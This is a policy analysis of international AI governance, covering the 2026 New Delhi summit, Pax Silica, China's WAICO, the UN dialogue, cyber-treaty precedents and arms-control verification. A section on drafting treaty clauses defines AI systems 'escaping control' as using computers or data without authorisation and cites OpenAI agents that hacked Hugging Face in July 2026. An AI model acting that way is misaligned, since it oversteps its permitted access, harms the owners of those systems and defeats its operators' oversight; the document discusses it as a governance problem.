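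India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026. Eighty-eight countries and international organisations endorsed the New Delhi declaration, including China and the two countries that had refused to sign the previous summit's declaration, the United States and Britain. The American delegation could sign while still rejecting global governance because the declaration's main proposals, such as a shared collection of AI tools, are voluntary.

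Because the host chose the guests, each summit was quick to arrange, and Britain could invite China without first persuading the rest of the G7. But each host also changed the focus. Britain concentrated on catastrophic risks, France added investment and the environment, and India turned to development. A government unhappy with one summit's text could wait for the next summit.

### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025, with Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel among the first signatories. The State Department coordinates it, and members sign a non-binding declaration on securing the supply of chips, AI and critical minerals. Ten more joined in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. According to Tanner and colleagues, they were the EU, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama and Kazakhstan. Taiwan endorsed the principles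 in a separate joint statement, another way to avoid naming it as a state.

Members don't have to be democracies. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, both ruled by monarchs, joined in January. They have money and energy for data centres, the Netherlands has ASML, and Chile has minerals. The group seems to choose countries that can contribute to an American-led supply chain and are willing to keep it out of China's control.

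So far Pax Silica has produced little besides its declaration. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July meeting at which several participants questioned what it had to offer without a public framework or roadmap. The State Department was planning three grants of between $1 million and $50 million, starting with a system to speed chips and minerals through Panama's ports. Many signatories instead wanted an assurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models. The US government had just held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and the declaration is non-binding, so it doesn't prevent the government from doing so again.

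### WAICO

Premier Li Qiang proposed China's organisation in July 2025. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu said then that it would start with technical and ethical guidelines and admit any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. A commentary by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) promised entry without ideological preconditions. It also reported that the US State Department objected because it feared an export of "techno-authoritarian governance".

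On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China and Maxim Oreshkin, a senior official in Putin's administration, signed for Russia, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more countries signed about two weeks later, Dominica on 30 July and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists all 37 signatories, with 16 in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. No G7 or EU country is on the list.

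Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the WAICO agreement article by article. WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Its functions are to match countries that need AI technology with countries that supply it, help members build capacity, encourage open-source work, and "align and coordinate" members' strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Any state may apply to join, but the Council, which includes all members, must approve the application. A member can leave with a year's notice.

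WAICO's Council first tries to reach consensus. If that fails, it can decide by a two-thirds vote of the members present and voting, provided two thirds of all members are present. If all 37 signatories ratified and only the minimum of 25 attended and voted, 17 votes would be enough. Magliveras describes no veto for China or any other member. Decisions are therefore harder to block in WAICO than in the Geneva weapons talks, which require consensus.

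The agreement enters into force after only three ratifications, and two states would then make a quorum. Magliveras worries that an organisation meant for the whole world could for a time be little more than a bilateral arrangement. But the low threshold protects it from the problem facing the Council of Europe convention, which has far more signatures than it needs but far too few ratifications.

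Magliveras also suggests that WAICO could issue binding principles without a new treaty. That seems doubtful, at least for now. WAICO's functions include coordinating members' rules, but nothing in his account of the agreement obliges a member to adopt a rule it dislikes or lets WAICO inspect a laboratory. Its majority votes therefore matter less, since the resulting decisions seem to be only advice.

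Critics disagree about how much WAICO will matter. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argues that training officials and setting standards gradually shapes what governments accept as normal, and that WAICO will spread a state-centred approach free of human rights law. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, thinks it will mostly house projects China already runs with individual countries. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in the July meeting leaned towards her view and saw more optics than commitment.

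WAICO's record up to the summer supports Blablová more than Caster. The concrete offers all came from China, which promised 5,000 training places over five years and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries, according to Caixin Global (2026). But Caster is describing a slow process, and a few months of evidence can't refute him. It will be useful to watch whose technical standards WAICO recommends. SESEC, a European project that follows standards in China, asks whether WAICO's open structure will lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese-led standards.

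### Countries on both sides

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in late June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev then offered to host WAICO's office for Central Asia, Caixin Global reports. A country with minerals to sell and data centres to build has little reason to choose between the two, because Pax Silica's declaration isn't binding and WAICO asks only for an annual contribution.

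Other countries are in a similar position to Kazakhstan. Kenya belongs to both the network of safety institutes and WAICO. Georgia signed the Council of Europe's convention on human rights and AI in 2024 and the WAICO agreement in 2026. The democracies Brazil and South Africa were founders of WAICO. Among the Gulf monarchies, Oman is in WAICO, while Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are in Pax Silica.

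The line between the two groups therefore follows income and alliances better than it follows the divide between democracies and autocracies. Most members of WAICO are developing countries that no American-led group had offered much. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) quotes an Asian diplomat as saying that China presented itself as speaking for countries "being left behind in the AI race". If so, an American offer of chips or model access might attract many of them, whatever their political systems.

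The Digital Cooperation Organization, based in Riyadh, has opened negotiations on its own AI treaty, according to a press release carried by Zawya. Neither the United States nor China is a member.

### The UN dialogue and its scientific panel

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to all 193 member states. The General Assembly created the dialogue and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus in August 2025, and restricted both to non-military AI. When the dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026, more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states took part, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026).

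The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes the dialogue's purpose as discussing international cooperation and sharing best practices. The co-chairs can summarise what governments said, but Magliveras points out that neither the dialogue nor the panel can produce binding law. The dialogue's future is uncertain because it has a mandate for only one more session.

The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity for three years, and no more than two may come from the same country. They review the evidence each year and must not prescribe policy. The co-chairs of the first report, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, declined to make recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The appointments still caused a dispute. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and Ukraine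 and Tunisia abstaining. American diplomats called the panel an overreach by the UN, but their objection didn't stop the Assembly, which could decide by majority.

The governments in Geneva had trouble finding common ground on values. EJIL: Talk! reviewed their statements and found that the EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly referred to human rights law, while Türkiye, Japan, and the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, didn't mention human rights. Japan has signed the Council of Europe's human rights convention, so leaving human rights out of a statement doesn't prove opposition to them. The only theme most delegations shared was access to AI technology and the ability to govern it.

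### Whether broader bodies agreed less

| Body or declaration | Members or signatories | Who decides on entry | Binding force | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Partnership on AI (2020) | 14 countries and the EU at first, 44 members from 2024 | Existing members | None | Expert reports |
| Safety institute network (2024) | 9 countries and the EU at launch | Existing members | None | Joint testing and methods |
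| Council of Europe convention (2024) | 20 states and the EU signed, only the EU ratified | Open to negotiating states, others need unanimous consent | Binding once in force | Duties on rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 countries and the EU | Britain | None | Shared account of frontier risks |
| Seoul ministers' statement (2024) | 27 countries and the EU, without China | South Korea and Britain | None | Plan to define severe risks |
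| Paris declaration (2025) | 61 signatories, without the US and Britain | France and India | None | Principles on inclusion and sustainability |
| New Delhi declaration (2026) | 88 countries and organisations | India | None | Voluntary cooperation and sharing of tools |
| Pax Silica (2025) | 24 signatories | United States | None | Supply chains for chips, AI and minerals |
| WAICO (2026) | 37 signatories | WAICO's Council | Treaty, in force after three ratifications | Capacity-building and coordination of standards |
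| UN Global Dialogue (2026) | Open to all 193 UN members | Automatic | None | Discussion |

At first sight, the table suggests that wider membership means weaker terms. The convention with binding duties came from a fairly small group, while the forum open to everyone is limited to discussion. The best evidence is from Bletchley, where a large group and a smaller one reached agreements on the same subject in the same week. The large group agreed on a description of the danger, and the smaller one agreed that governments should test models. In Seoul, the ministers' plan for risk thresholds was also more specific than anything in the Bletchley declaration, which China had signed six months earlier.

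But the small groups' promises, though more specific, were not much firmer. The testing arrangement was voluntary, and the plan for thresholds came to nothing in Paris. Pax Silica has fewer signatories and a weaker legal form than WAICO. No authoritarian great power took part in the Council of Europe's negotiations, but the negotiators still exempted national security and left the treatment of companies largely to each party, because the United States and the EU disagreed.

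The comparison is also rough, because these bodies deal with different subjects and the American government changed halfway through. Whether a government signs probably depends more on what it would have to accept than on the number of signatories. The United States refused to sign in Paris, where the text had 61 signatories, but signed in New Delhi, where the text had 88 and contained less that Washington disliked. The Bletchley and New Delhi declarations are the only ones in the table that both Washington and Beijing have signed, and neither is specific enough for one government to accuse the other of breaking it.

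## Writing terms that democracies and authoritarian states can both sign

Rival governments can agree on a vague text more easily than on one that requires something, because each can read its own policy into vague wording. Diplomats from democracies and authoritarian states use many of the same words, including "security", "sovereignty" and "human rights", but mean different things by them, and each side fears that signing will endorse the other's practice. The two sides have had this argument about the internet since 1998, when Russia first raised information security at the UN.

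### What the words mean

American and European officials mostly use "cybersecurity" to mean protecting computers, networks and data from intruders. Russian and Chinese officials prefer "information security", which also covers what people read and watch. In 2009 Russia, China and four Central Asian states signed an agreement on information security through the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional security group. Writing in Just Security, Alexander Seger, a former executive secretary of the committee that oversees the Budapest cybercrime convention, quotes the agreement's description of "harmful" information. It includes information that distorts people's view of the political system or government policy, so a critical newspaper article can count as a security threat, just as a computer virus can.

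Every government claims sovereignty, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. Traditionally it means that one state may not exercise authority on another's territory. *An Analysis of the International Code of Conduct for Information Security* (McKune, 2015) quotes a broader Chinese version, in which governments may make internet policy to suit their "national conditions" and no country may use the internet to interfere in another's affairs. Under this version, a foreign news site could count as interference. But Russia and China also complained, as did many developing countries, that leaving the internet to companies and engineers favoured the West, where most of the important companies were. The Snowden disclosures of 2013 made this complaint more convincing.

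The disagreement affected the wording of the code of conduct that McKune analyses, which China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan sent to the UN General Assembly in September 2011. States that chose to subscribe would help to curb information that incited terrorism, secessionism or extremism, or that undermined other countries' stability or their "spiritual and cultural environment". People would have the right to seek and share information, provided they complied with national law. That right added little, because national law in these countries already banned a good deal of political criticism.

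In January 2015 the sponsors, now joined by Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, submitted a revised version. McKune's comparison shows that they dropped the phrase about the spiritual and cultural environment and replaced the reference to national law with one to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on those rights. But they mostly quoted the part of the covenant that lets states restrict expression, such as to protect national security or public order, and they left out privacy. They also added a promise not to use information technology to undermine other states' stability. McKune suspects that they wanted to present their existing censorship as compatible with international law. The new wording was easier for democracies to accept, though the sponsors hadn't changed their practices. The General Assembly never adopted the code.

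### The Dubai conference of 2012

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, called the Dubai conference to update the 1988 rules on how countries connect their telephone and data networks. ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai* describes how delegates from 151 states got past several disputes about content. Some delegates wanted a rule against spam, but others worried that it would become a rule about what messages contained. The delegates left the word "spam" out of the final text, asked states only to "endeavour" to limit "unsolicited bulk electronic communications", and added that the rules don't address content.

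Two votes then broke the consensus. Ermert (2012), in *WCIT Split After Split "Vote" On Internet Governance Resolution*, reported from the conference that late one night the chair asked for a "sense of the room" on an internet resolution that wasn't part of the treaty. The chair saw a majority of name plates raised and declared the resolution adopted. The ITU normally decides by consensus, and its secretary-general had said it would do so in Dubai. The American ambassador, Terry Kramer, had just told delegates that his country hadn't come to discuss the internet.

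The other vote was about human rights. Delegates had agreed on a sentence in the preamble that committed states to apply the rules in line with their human rights obligations. Some wanted to add that member states have a right of access to international telecommunication services. Opponents answered that human rights belong to individuals, not to states, but the majority voted to add the right of access.

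Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign the treaty, 89 did and 55 did not, according to ITU's *The treaty signing process explained*. Not all of the 55 had rejected it, since many said they needed to consult their capitals first. Kenya, Costa Rica and Colombia did not sign, nor did the United States, the EU countries and Japan, so the split wasn't simply between rich and poor countries.

The failure did little practical harm, because the 1988 rules still apply between a country that joined the new treaty and one that didn't. An AI agreement would have no older treaty to fall back on. The majority at the conference might have persuaded more of the 55 to sign by giving up the two disputed texts, a non-binding resolution and one sentence in the preamble.

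### The Budapest and UN cybercrime conventions

The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001 requires its parties to outlaw offences such as hacking and computer fraud, to give their police powers to secure electronic evidence, and to help one another's investigations. Russia was a member of the Council and took part in the drafting, but never signed. Its main stated objection was to Article 32, which lets investigators obtain data stored in another party's territory without its government's permission if someone with the legal right to disclose the data consents. Russian officials called this a breach of sovereignty. Seger, a former official of the convention, answers that ministers of the G8, which then included Russia, had agreed to the provision in Moscow in 1999. He thinks Russia stayed out because it wanted to control information and had little interest in cooperating against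 cybercrime. His former role means he is hardly neutral, but the Moscow agreement supports his view.

Russia campaigned for a UN treaty instead. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start negotiations. The talks opened in February 2022, four days after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia's draft covered far more than hacking, including "extremist" activity and the use of digital data to mislead people.

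The final treaty looks much more like the Budapest Convention than the Russian draft. The European Commission's *Annex 3 to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) reproduces the text. The treaty covers hacking, fraud, child sexual abuse material and a few similar offences. Parties must carry it out in line with their human rights obligations, and Article 6 adds that nothing in it permits the suppression of rights such as freedom of expression. Police powers need safeguards under national law, including proportionality. A government can refuse to help with an investigation if the act isn't a crime in its own country, or if it has substantial grounds to believe the request aims to punish someone for their political opinions, religion or ethnic origin. Iran, with Russia's support, tried to have the safeguards voted out and failed.

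Critics think the safeguards are too weak. ARTICLE 19 (2024) objected that Article 6 holds a state only to the human rights obligations it already has. This matters for China, which signed the civil and political rights covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it. The UN's human rights office, OHCHR, supported the ban on suppressing rights but wanted Article 6 to name the covenant. The *Joint Statement on the Signing of the UN Convention on Cybercrime*, from epicenter.works and other campaign groups, objects that the parties cannot suspend a state that systematically violates rights.

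Seventy-one states and the EU signed the UN Cybercrime Convention in Hanoi in October 2025. By early December 2026 it had 96 signatories (Propp, 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*). They include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but also Britain, Canada, Australia and two thirds of the EU's members. Indonesia signed in September 2026. The United States has not signed.

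Only three countries, Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, have ratified the convention, which needs 40 ratifications. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* shows that all three have opted out of letting the International Court of Justice settle disputes. Qatar has also excluded the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images, saying they contradict Islamic law and national values. Even Russia plans to ratify with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism,’ ‘subversion’*.

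### The UN norms on state behaviour

The cybercrime conventions deal with criminals. The UN has relied on groups of experts, working by consensus, to address what governments do to each other's computers. One group, with experts from 20 states including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms in its *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). Under these norms, states should not, among other things, damage other countries' critical infrastructure in breach of international law, knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber operations, or attack the emergency teams that respond to computer incidents. The experts affirmed both sovereignty and human rights, but only "noted" the code of conduct. They also recommended that governments name contacts for serious incidents, much as Washington and Beijing have since agreed to do for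 AI.

The report lists the principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction, which come from the laws of war, but avoids saying outright that those laws apply to cyber operations. In 2017 the next group tried to settle this, along with the rights to self-defence and countermeasures, but broke up without a report. The American expert wanted explicit language. Cuba's expert replied that it would legitimise treating cyberspace as a battlefield, and by most accounts Russia and China agreed with Cuba.

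In 2018 the UN General Assembly set up two competing processes on cybersecurity: an expert group proposed by the United States and a working group, open to every member, proposed by Russia. Both produced consensus reports in 2021. A second open working group agreed in 2025 to create a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, which held an organisational meeting in March 2026 and was due to start work in July. *Has Russia Overplayed Its Hand in UN Cyber Negotiations?* (Pavlova, Painter and Ashton-Hart, 2026) reports that Russia used the March meeting to reopen points that governments had already settled, such as who outside government may take part. Russia still wants a binding treaty on information security. Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria co-sponsored the draft it submitted in 2023.

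### What each drafting method cost

The cybercrime negotiators succeeded partly because they narrowed the subject to a danger that every government recognises. People lose money to online fraud in democracies and authoritarian states alike. According to CADE's *UN approves its first comprehensive convention on cybercrime*, the chair stressed that the treaty prohibits certain acts by individuals and does not regulate the behaviour of states. As a result, it does little about hackers whom a government employs or protects. Seger, who calls Russia the largest source of cybercrime, expects the treaty to have little effect there.

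Leaving a term undefined saves time at the conference but causes disagreements later. The Dubai delegates kept the 1988 definition of "telecommunication", which covers any transmission of signs, writing, images or sounds. Some governments read it as including the internet. The 2015 experts could agree because they didn't name the laws of war, and their successors failed to reach agreement when they tried to name them.

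A similar method is to let each country's law define the term. Under the UN cybercrime convention, governments share electronic evidence about any "serious crime", meaning an offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A government that can jail its critics for four years can therefore ask other governments for evidence about them. Britain could refuse such a request, but a government that also jails its critics might agree to it.

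Rights safeguards have the same main weakness, since they work only if the government that receives a request wants to use them. They are still worth having, because they give an official in a democracy a legal reason to say no, and Seger sees them as a precedent for future UN treaties on crime. But Pavlova and colleagues argue that by negotiating for safeguards, the democracies gave legitimacy to a process they had opposed and put at risk their own goal of keeping Budapest as the main cybercrime treaty. So far Budapest has gained from the competition. Many more countries joined it once the UN talks began, and Pavlova and colleagues count 83 members now.

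Negotiators can also leave the hardest part of a text for a later agreement. Russia wanted a long list of extra offences in the cybercrime convention. As a compromise, the General Assembly adopted the convention without them in December 2024, and in the same resolution ordered talks on a protocol that could add more crimes. Russia therefore made few permanent concessions. Its 2026 draft protocol covers extremism, offences involving "historical content" and the criminal use of AI. China wants to criminalise the deliberate spreading of false information with AI, according to *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026). Anjum and Abdalla argue that the convention already applies to crimes committed with new technology, and that using AI doesn't by itself make an act a new kind of crime.

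The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want proof of a gap in the law before they add anything. Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions* reports that the United States calls the whole exercise premature. The committee meets again in January 2027 and still hasn't agreed on rules for how outside groups can participate. Splitting the text got a fairly good convention adopted, but negotiators who use this method for AI should promise a second round in the first text only if they want one.

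Voluntary norms are the easiest rules to agree on and to ignore. The experts finished their norms in June 2015. That December, hackers cut the power to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine, and Western governments later blamed Russian military intelligence. The norm on critical infrastructure gave those governments a standard to cite, but it didn't prevent the attack. Two governments can make more specific promises to each other, as the United States and China did in September 2015 when they agreed not to steal commercial secrets by hacking. At the UN, consensus also gives each state a chance to remove whatever might embarrass it. Pavlova and colleagues say that China insisted on deleting from a later report a paragraph that would have made states responsible for hackers working for them from their territory. They doubt that a binding treaty would do better, since Russia violates binding rules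 as well.

### A clause on AI systems that escape control

An AI agreement might contain a clause like this:

> A party that learns that an AI system has escaped its operator's control shall promptly notify every state that the system could seriously harm.

Almost everyone could accept the purpose, but "control" is ambiguous. In September 2025 the members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, including China, Russia and Iran, promised in their Tianjin Declaration to improve the "controllability" of AI. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* reproduces the declaration's AI passages, which don't mention human rights. Chinese regulators already check that models conform to socialist values, so a chatbot that praised Taiwanese independence could count as being out of control. The clause needs a technical definition and an exclusion like the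 one in Dubai:

> A system has escaped if it is using computers, accounts or data without authorisation from its operator or the owner of those resources. This article does not cover the content of a system's answers.

This would have covered the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. A definition limited to systems their operator can't stop might have missed them, if the company could have shut them down once it noticed.

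The text would probably need two more sentences. One would state that a notice is not an admission of legal responsibility. China's objection to the paragraph on hackers suggests that it would otherwise refuse. The other would exempt military systems. The convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, written in the months after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, has a similar exemption. It doesn't require notice of accidents with nuclear weapons, although the nuclear powers said they would give it voluntarily. An AI exemption would leave out some of the most dangerous systems, but armies are unlikely to report on themselves to their rivals.

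With those changes, the United States and China could both sign, since they already have a channel for such warnings and the clause creates no international authority. The EU could sign easily because its AI Act already makes developers of the most capable general models report serious incidents. Countries without laboratories, such as Kenya, would receive warnings and rarely have to send any. Russia would be in much the same position, so it has little reason to refuse. Its presence might worry the others, because a detailed notice could reveal a security hole to Russian hackers. The parties should tell each recipient only what it needs to protect itself.

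The word "learns" makes the clause easy for Washington to accept, because the government must pass on what it knows but companies don't have to tell it anything. The word also weakens the clause, since a government can avoid the duty by not asking its companies. A stronger version would require each party to make its companies report, which in the United States would probably need an act of Congress.

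### A clause on democratic processes

A second clause might read:

> Parties shall ensure that AI systems respect democratic processes.

The EU, Canada and Japan could sign this clause because they have already accepted a similar one in the Council of Europe's AI convention. The Trump administration might not, because it could see the clause as a demand that companies police political speech.

China might well sign a clause meant to protect voters, since it calls its own system a democracy and has endorsed the G20's wording on democratic values. It could then treat the clause as a duty to stop AI from spreading criticism of the National People's Congress, and its proposal on false information suggests how it might enforce that duty. Russia could do the same for criticism of its elections. Both governments could cite the treaty to justify censorship.

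China and Russia would refuse to sign an agreement that specified free elections, opposition parties and an independent press. Broader words wouldn't help much either. According to EJIL: Talk!, the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China at the UN's dialogue in Geneva avoided even "dignity" and "freedom".

A much narrower clause could attract all of these governments:

> No party shall use AI systems to alter votes, voter rolls or election computers in another state.

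This term fits both the 2015 norm on critical infrastructure and the principle of non-interference that China and Russia put in their own code of conduct. It protects voters from foreign hackers but not from their own government, so it would do nothing for voters in Russia. It also doesn't cover AI-written propaganda. Adding "foreign influence" would please China and Russia, but they could use the wording against foreign journalists and exiled critics, so democracies should resist it. Russia's signature would also be worth little without a way to detect violations. Seger lists elections in the United States, Germany, Moldova and Romania among Russia's targets, though the Russian government denies interfering.

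The notice clause therefore belongs in an agreement with China, and with Russia if it will join, while the clause on democratic processes fits better in one among governments that already roughly agree on what "democratic processes" means.

### People living under surveillance

A treaty limited to clauses like the first would do nothing for people whose governments use AI to watch and censor them. FDD (2025), a hawkish think tank in Washington, makes a related objection to the UN cybercrime convention. It argues that the US and its partners should oppose digital authoritarianism in treaties as firmly as anywhere else, and should promote the Budapest Convention instead. A government that signed an AI safety treaty could present itself as a responsible power, and its partners might hesitate to criticise what it did at home for fear of losing its cooperation.

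The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 offers some historical support for putting rights and security in the same text. In it, the Soviet Union made promises on human rights in return for recognition of Europe's post-war borders. The promises were not legally binding, and the Soviet government imprisoned many of the people who tried to monitor compliance. But dissidents across the Soviet bloc used the text to organise and attract support abroad, and many historians think it helped weaken communist rule.

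Democracies can pursue rights in a separate agreement, where reluctant governments can't water down the wording, but it won't protect people in China unless China joins. The better argument for keeping rights out of the safety treaty is that a rights clause there probably wouldn't protect them either, because their government would sign only a version it could interpret for itself. The Helsinki Accords worked as well as they did partly because the Soviet Union badly wanted them. But the United States and Europe need protection from dangerous AI systems as much as China does, so they would put their own people at risk by walking away over rights.

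Negotiators can at least make sure that a safety treaty doesn't make surveillance worse. Notices about escaped systems could leave out users' personal data. The parties could copy the cybercrime convention's rule that a government may refuse a request for help if it has good reason to think the request targets someone for their political opinions. If richer members offered others help with AI safety, they could exclude equipment and software for monitoring the public.

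## Checking compliance when governments do not trust each other

The most common objection to an AI treaty with China or Russia is that their governments would sign it and then cheat. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American think tank, argues that American officials make cheating easier. It says they are "loath to call out and seriously act upon opponents' non-compliance" because they want to protect the process, and that they keep honouring an agreement long after the other side has stopped.

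The objection depends partly on how honest authoritarian governments are and on whether anyone would catch them cheating in time. Political scientists have mostly studied honesty, but for AI the chance of detection probably matters more.

### Whether authoritarian governments break more promises

Democracies can be expected to keep their word more often, because a prime minister who breaks a popular treaty can lose the next election, courts and parliaments make sudden changes of policy difficult, and journalists may uncover secret violations. The political scientist Brett Ashley Leeds argued in *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation* (1999) that institutions like these affect how credible a leader's promises are. She tested the argument on pairs of countries between 1953 and 1978 and found that two democracies, or two autocracies, were more likely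 to cooperate than a mixed pair such as the United States and China. *Beneath the Surface* (Davis and Leeds, 1999) examined the full range of friendly and hostile dealings in the same years and concluded that peace between democracies is only the most visible effect of domestic politics on foreign relations.

But these studies measured cooperation, and a government that cooperates often may still break its agreements. The studies also treated all autocracies as one group. In 2014, Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez compared different types of autocracy. They reasoned that a leader whose party can discipline or replace him faces some of the same constraints as an elected leader, and they found that single-party regimes cooperated more than other autocracies.

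In *Can You Trust a Dictator*, Chyzh (2014) found that autocracies where one person dominates the ruling party, which Chyzh calls "bossism", were more likely than democracies to sign agreements and less likely to comply with them. Other autocracies differed little or not at all from democracies. Governments of every type were also less likely to comply when their partner was a boss, so some of the noncompliance in agreements with bosses comes from their partners.

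Russia under Putin fits the description of bossism fairly well. China is harder to place. After Mao Zedong died in 1976, its leaders gradually began to share power and hand over the top job on a schedule, but Xi Jinping removed the presidential term limit in 2018 and began a third term as party leader in 2022. If Chyzh's result holds, China has been moving from a group that complies about as well as democracies towards the group that complies less well.

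This research is limited because governments choose which treaties to sign. Democratic leaders who expect consequences for breaking a promise will avoid promises they might have to break, so their good record may partly reflect easier treaties. Compliance also depends on the subject of the treaty. Autocracies sign investment treaties more readily than democracies do, and seem to keep them at least as well. Few treaties have required a government to limit something it values as much as AI. The research gives a reason to be wary of Russia and a weaker reason to be wary of China, but negotiators can't use it to predict whether either would keep a cap on training.

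### Treaties that democracies left

Democracies have ended important arms agreements too, usually by leaving them openly. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles, so that neither side could hope to strike first and then block the retaliation. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), the Nixon administration negotiated it for several purposes, including stability and advantage over the Soviet Union. By 2001 George W. Bush no longer thought the treaty served American interests, because he wanted defences against countries such as North Korea. He gave the required six months' notice and did not accuse Russia of breaking the treaty. In 2018 Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear agreement with Iran, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was within its limits.

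In 2023, Russia stopped taking part in the inspections and data exchanges under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* describes this as part of a longer decline in arms control, in which the two sides had already abandoned treaties on intermediate-range missiles, observation flights and conventional forces in Europe. New START expired in February 2026.

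Leaving a treaty with notice is lawful and, unlike secret cheating, gives the other side time to react, but the notice period has to be long enough to be useful. Finke recommends four months' notice for an AI agreement, which is shorter than the notice period in roughly 70% of the 86 agreements in the study he uses for comparison. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably worry about what the next American president will do in those four months, just as an American negotiator worries about a hidden data centre. Each side would want to know at any given time how much computing power the other could switch to training if it left.

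### Why rivals rarely accept inspection

If each side could see everything the other did, neither would need to trust the other. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that cheating can't fully explain arms races, because a government can always prove that it is complying by letting inspectors in. They attribute arms races partly to what else the inspectors would see. A visit to check that a base holds no banned missiles may also show how to attack the base.

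They set this out in a model in which state A monitors state B. B can try to arm in secret at a cost *k*. The attempt succeeds in a given period with probability *λ*, and if it fails, A detects it with probability *τ*. Success would improve B's position by *G*. The deal saves the two sides *S* in total by avoiding an arms race, and this is the most that A can offer B and later take away. Leaving out a small adjustment for delay, B complies if

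[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The left side is what B expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it expects to gain.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose *G* is 60, *S* is 10 and *k* is 1. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, the right side is 5, and A must have at least a 44% chance of detecting a failed attempt. If the chance of success rises to 15%, the required chance of detection rises to 76%. A technology that lets cheaters succeed faster therefore needs much closer monitoring.

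Suppose that inspections thorough enough to give A more than a 60% chance of detecting a violation would also show A how to cripple B's forces. B then can't safely accept inspections that thorough. A deal is possible if A needs a 44% chance of detection, but not if it needs 76%, even though both sides would prefer a deal to an arms race.

Iraq is a clear example of how inspections can threaten a government's security. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors, which American officials took as a sign of guilt. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The sites where Iraq was most obstructive included Saddam's palaces and the offices of the agency that both hid weapons and protected him. Inspections thorough enough to satisfy the United States would also have helped Saddam's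 enemies find him.

The trade-off also helps explain why the great powers limited battleships between the world wars but not aircraft or armies. Spies and newspapers could count battleships, which took years to build in open dockyards. Checking aircraft would have required inspectors in civilian factories. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have exposed its military shortages, which the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard".

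According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races in their cases account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. The trade-off may not have caused all of that arming, since other disputes also kept these rivals apart. In their account, an inspection gives away more in a country where the government controls the press and the army runs the relevant sites, because outsiders know less to begin with. China could therefore resist inspections even if it did not plan to cheat.

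### The Biological Weapons Convention

The treaty banning biological weapons did not provide for inspections. Nixon ended the American programme in November 1969, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then led the negotiations. The treaty opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its members promised never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. A government that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

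The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and other civilian products but secretly developed weapons from diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk leaked anthrax spores into the air, killing at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible for years.

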